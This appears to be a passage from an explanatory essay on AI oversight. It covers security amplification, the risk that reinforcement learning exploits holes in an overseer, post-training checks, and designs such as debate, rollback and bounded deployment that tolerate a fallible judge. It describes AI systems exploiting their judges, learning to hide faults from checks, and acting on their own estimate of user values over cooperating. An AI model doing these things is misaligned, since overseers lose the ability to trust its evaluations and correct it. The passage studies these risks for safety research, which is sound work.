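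If the smallest parts are all simpler than the simplest attack on a person, a group that sees only those parts should resist attacks that would fool one member. Christiano estimated that ten people could write about two million test questions a year. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but not assuming the same of 10³⁰. He also expected someone to find a better definition of complexity.

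The method has costs and limits, several of which Christiano pointed out himself:

- **Lost abilities:** A translator may know French without being able to explain how. If no worker sees a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may only be able to recommend a dictionary.
- **Bad behaviour from good parts:** One worker might ask what the user wants, and another might ask which action best serves those values. Both questions are reasonable, but together they could produce a system that acts on its own estimate of the user's values instead of cooperating with the user.
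- **A secure starting point:** If random inputs often make the first system fail, amplification probably can't repair it.

Christiano later added a note to the original proposal saying that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it had become clear that meta-execution could not work on its own.

Even a perfect method of amplification would leave the weaknesses that learning introduces, which Christiano treated as a separate problem. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 attempts to find a copied weakness, and each round doubles this number, so that it reaches 16,000 after four rounds. If every newly trained model also has an introduced weakness that takes 10,000 attempts to find, the attacker will use that one instead, and further rounds add no protection. Amplification might make the previous model's introduced weaknesses harder to reach, but the next model still has to learn from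 examples, which can introduce new ones, so the final system can be no more secure than its last round of training allows.

### Should a model imitate or seek approval?

In 2019, Wei Dai asked Christiano why some researchers were moving from imitation to reinforcement learning for iterated amplification. Dai argued that if the overseer's evaluation method has a security hole, reinforcement learning with enough computation will eventually produce an output that exploits it, and the high reward will make such outputs more common. The overseer can be much less secure if the model only imitates its answers.

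Christiano had doubts about imitation in later rounds, when one model has to copy a whole group of people and assistants. Dai agreed that a model would eventually lack the capacity to do this. Christiano suggested keeping the trained policy close to an imitation, as a KL penalty does, but he thought developers would have to fix the security holes anyway. To compete with other systems, a system needs to search many possible actions for the highest-scoring one, and that search can also find a security hole.

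Dai replied that a search run by the overseer is probably safer than reinforcement learning, because the overseer knows the situation and can decide how many actions to consider and which kinds to avoid. In reinforcement learning, developers have to choose the safeguards in advance and apply them to every situation.

The earlier best-of-n sampling example gives each of them some support. An answer with the rare flaw usually won when the judge chose from 10,000 answers, so selection alone can expose a weakness in the judge, as Christiano said. Such an answer hardly ever won when there were only 100 to choose from, so an overseer who limits the search avoids most of the damage. The results from AI feedback support Dai's concern about reinforcement learning, since the policy quickly found its judge's weakness.

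Christiano said he mostly hoped to solve the problem with security amplification. Dai worried that meta-execution would create flaws of its own, because breaking a task into parts is like programming, where people make mistakes.

In an earlier exchange, Christiano and Dai discussed how to make a system withstand attackers as capable as the best AI that anyone could build with the available computing power. Christiano thought adversarial training was the only promising method, perhaps with red teams, groups that deliberately look for failures. Dai objected that a red team might not be able to find every weakness, and that somebody also has to recognise the ones it finds as failures. Later experiments with reward models and Go programs support the first objection, since training these systems against known attacks often left them vulnerable to new ones.

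### Checks after training

A judge that only inspects a finished system faces much less optimisation pressure, because the system gets no reward for passing and usually can't make repeated attempts. But developers are unlikely to discard an expensive system over one failed test. They will probably change the training and test again, which puts some pressure on the judge.

Suppose a check misses a serious fault 10% of the time, and developers keep retraining the system without fixing the fault. If each attempt is independent, the chance that a faulty system passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If one does pass, the developers have unintentionally selected a system that passes the check despite the fault.

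Developers could instead train the system to pass the check. Hubinger writes that this discourages faults from the start, whereas an occasional check may come too late if the system has already learned to hide them. He adds that a system trained this way may learn to pass the check without meeting the condition it is supposed to test. Using a check in training therefore makes it the kind of judge that FAR.AI rated as high-risk.

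FAR.AI's low-to-medium rating for auditing tools covers only the risk that a system will exploit them. A tool can also fail without being exploited. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, a safety judge failed on replies to direct requests.

### Designs that tolerate a fallible judge

FAR.AI was more hopeful about limiting the damage from a weak judge than about making judges fully robust. It suggested, among other things, using several kinds of checks and stopping the main system from querying any not needed for training. If the system fools some checks, another may still raise a warning.

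Buhl and colleagues propose running n debates about a research paper and using the paper only if it passes every one. As with ensembles of judges, this helps only if the checks fail in different ways. If a false paper has a 20% chance of passing each debate and the results are independent, it has a 0.03% chance of passing all five of five debates. But if the paper contains an argument that always fools the judge, it will pass every debate.

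Juries have the same limitation. Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining model judges significantly improved their accuracy, even with more judges. When similar judges discussed a case, those in a correct minority switched answers more often than those in an incorrect minority. The reverse happened in groups of different kinds of judge.

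Developers can also collect fresh labels and return the policy to an earlier state, as Gleave suggested in his dispute with Greenblatt. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested related methods over four rounds. In each round, they collected comparisons of the current policy's answers, trained a new reward model and trained the policy again. A larger reward model stood in for the human labellers.

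| Choice in each round | Options tested | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the new reward model | Latest round only, a sample from all rounds, or everything so far | Everything so far |
| Reward for the policy | Latest reward model, or a combination of all of them | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting point for the policy | Original policy, latest policy, or a blend | Original policy |

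Fresh labels helped substantially. After one round, heavy optimisation pushed the policy's true score below zero, while the methods that reset the policy kept it positive after four rounds. Policies that continued from their latest state did not recover easily from earlier overoptimisation. The paper attributes this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. The result is therefore evidence that exploiting a judge can do lasting damage, but not that the policy had learned to hide bad behaviour.

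Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Resetting the policy also discards any useful behaviour it had learned. Because the simulated labellers defined what counted as a good answer, the study could not show what happens when people are fooled as well as the learned judge.

Rollback can also help detect exploits. FAR.AI suggested training one copy of the main system with the earlier judge and another with the updated one. If the two copies behave very differently, one possible reason is that the earlier judge had a weakness that training exploited.

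Another option is to use the system only where a few mistakes do little harm. If one decision can cause at most ρ units of damage, and developers retrain after every k decisions, the damage before the next correction is at most ρk. Buhl and colleagues would keep their research agent in an offline data centre, let it work for perhaps 12 hours at a time and then reset everything. They would continue to train it through debate throughout.

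This limits the damage from errors the judge eventually recognises. But if the judge keeps making the same error, retraining will not correct it, and the harm can build up over many rounds. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, and require the setting to be safe even then. They also exclude questions involving value judgements, and chose AI research partly because they expect people to have less systematic bias there.
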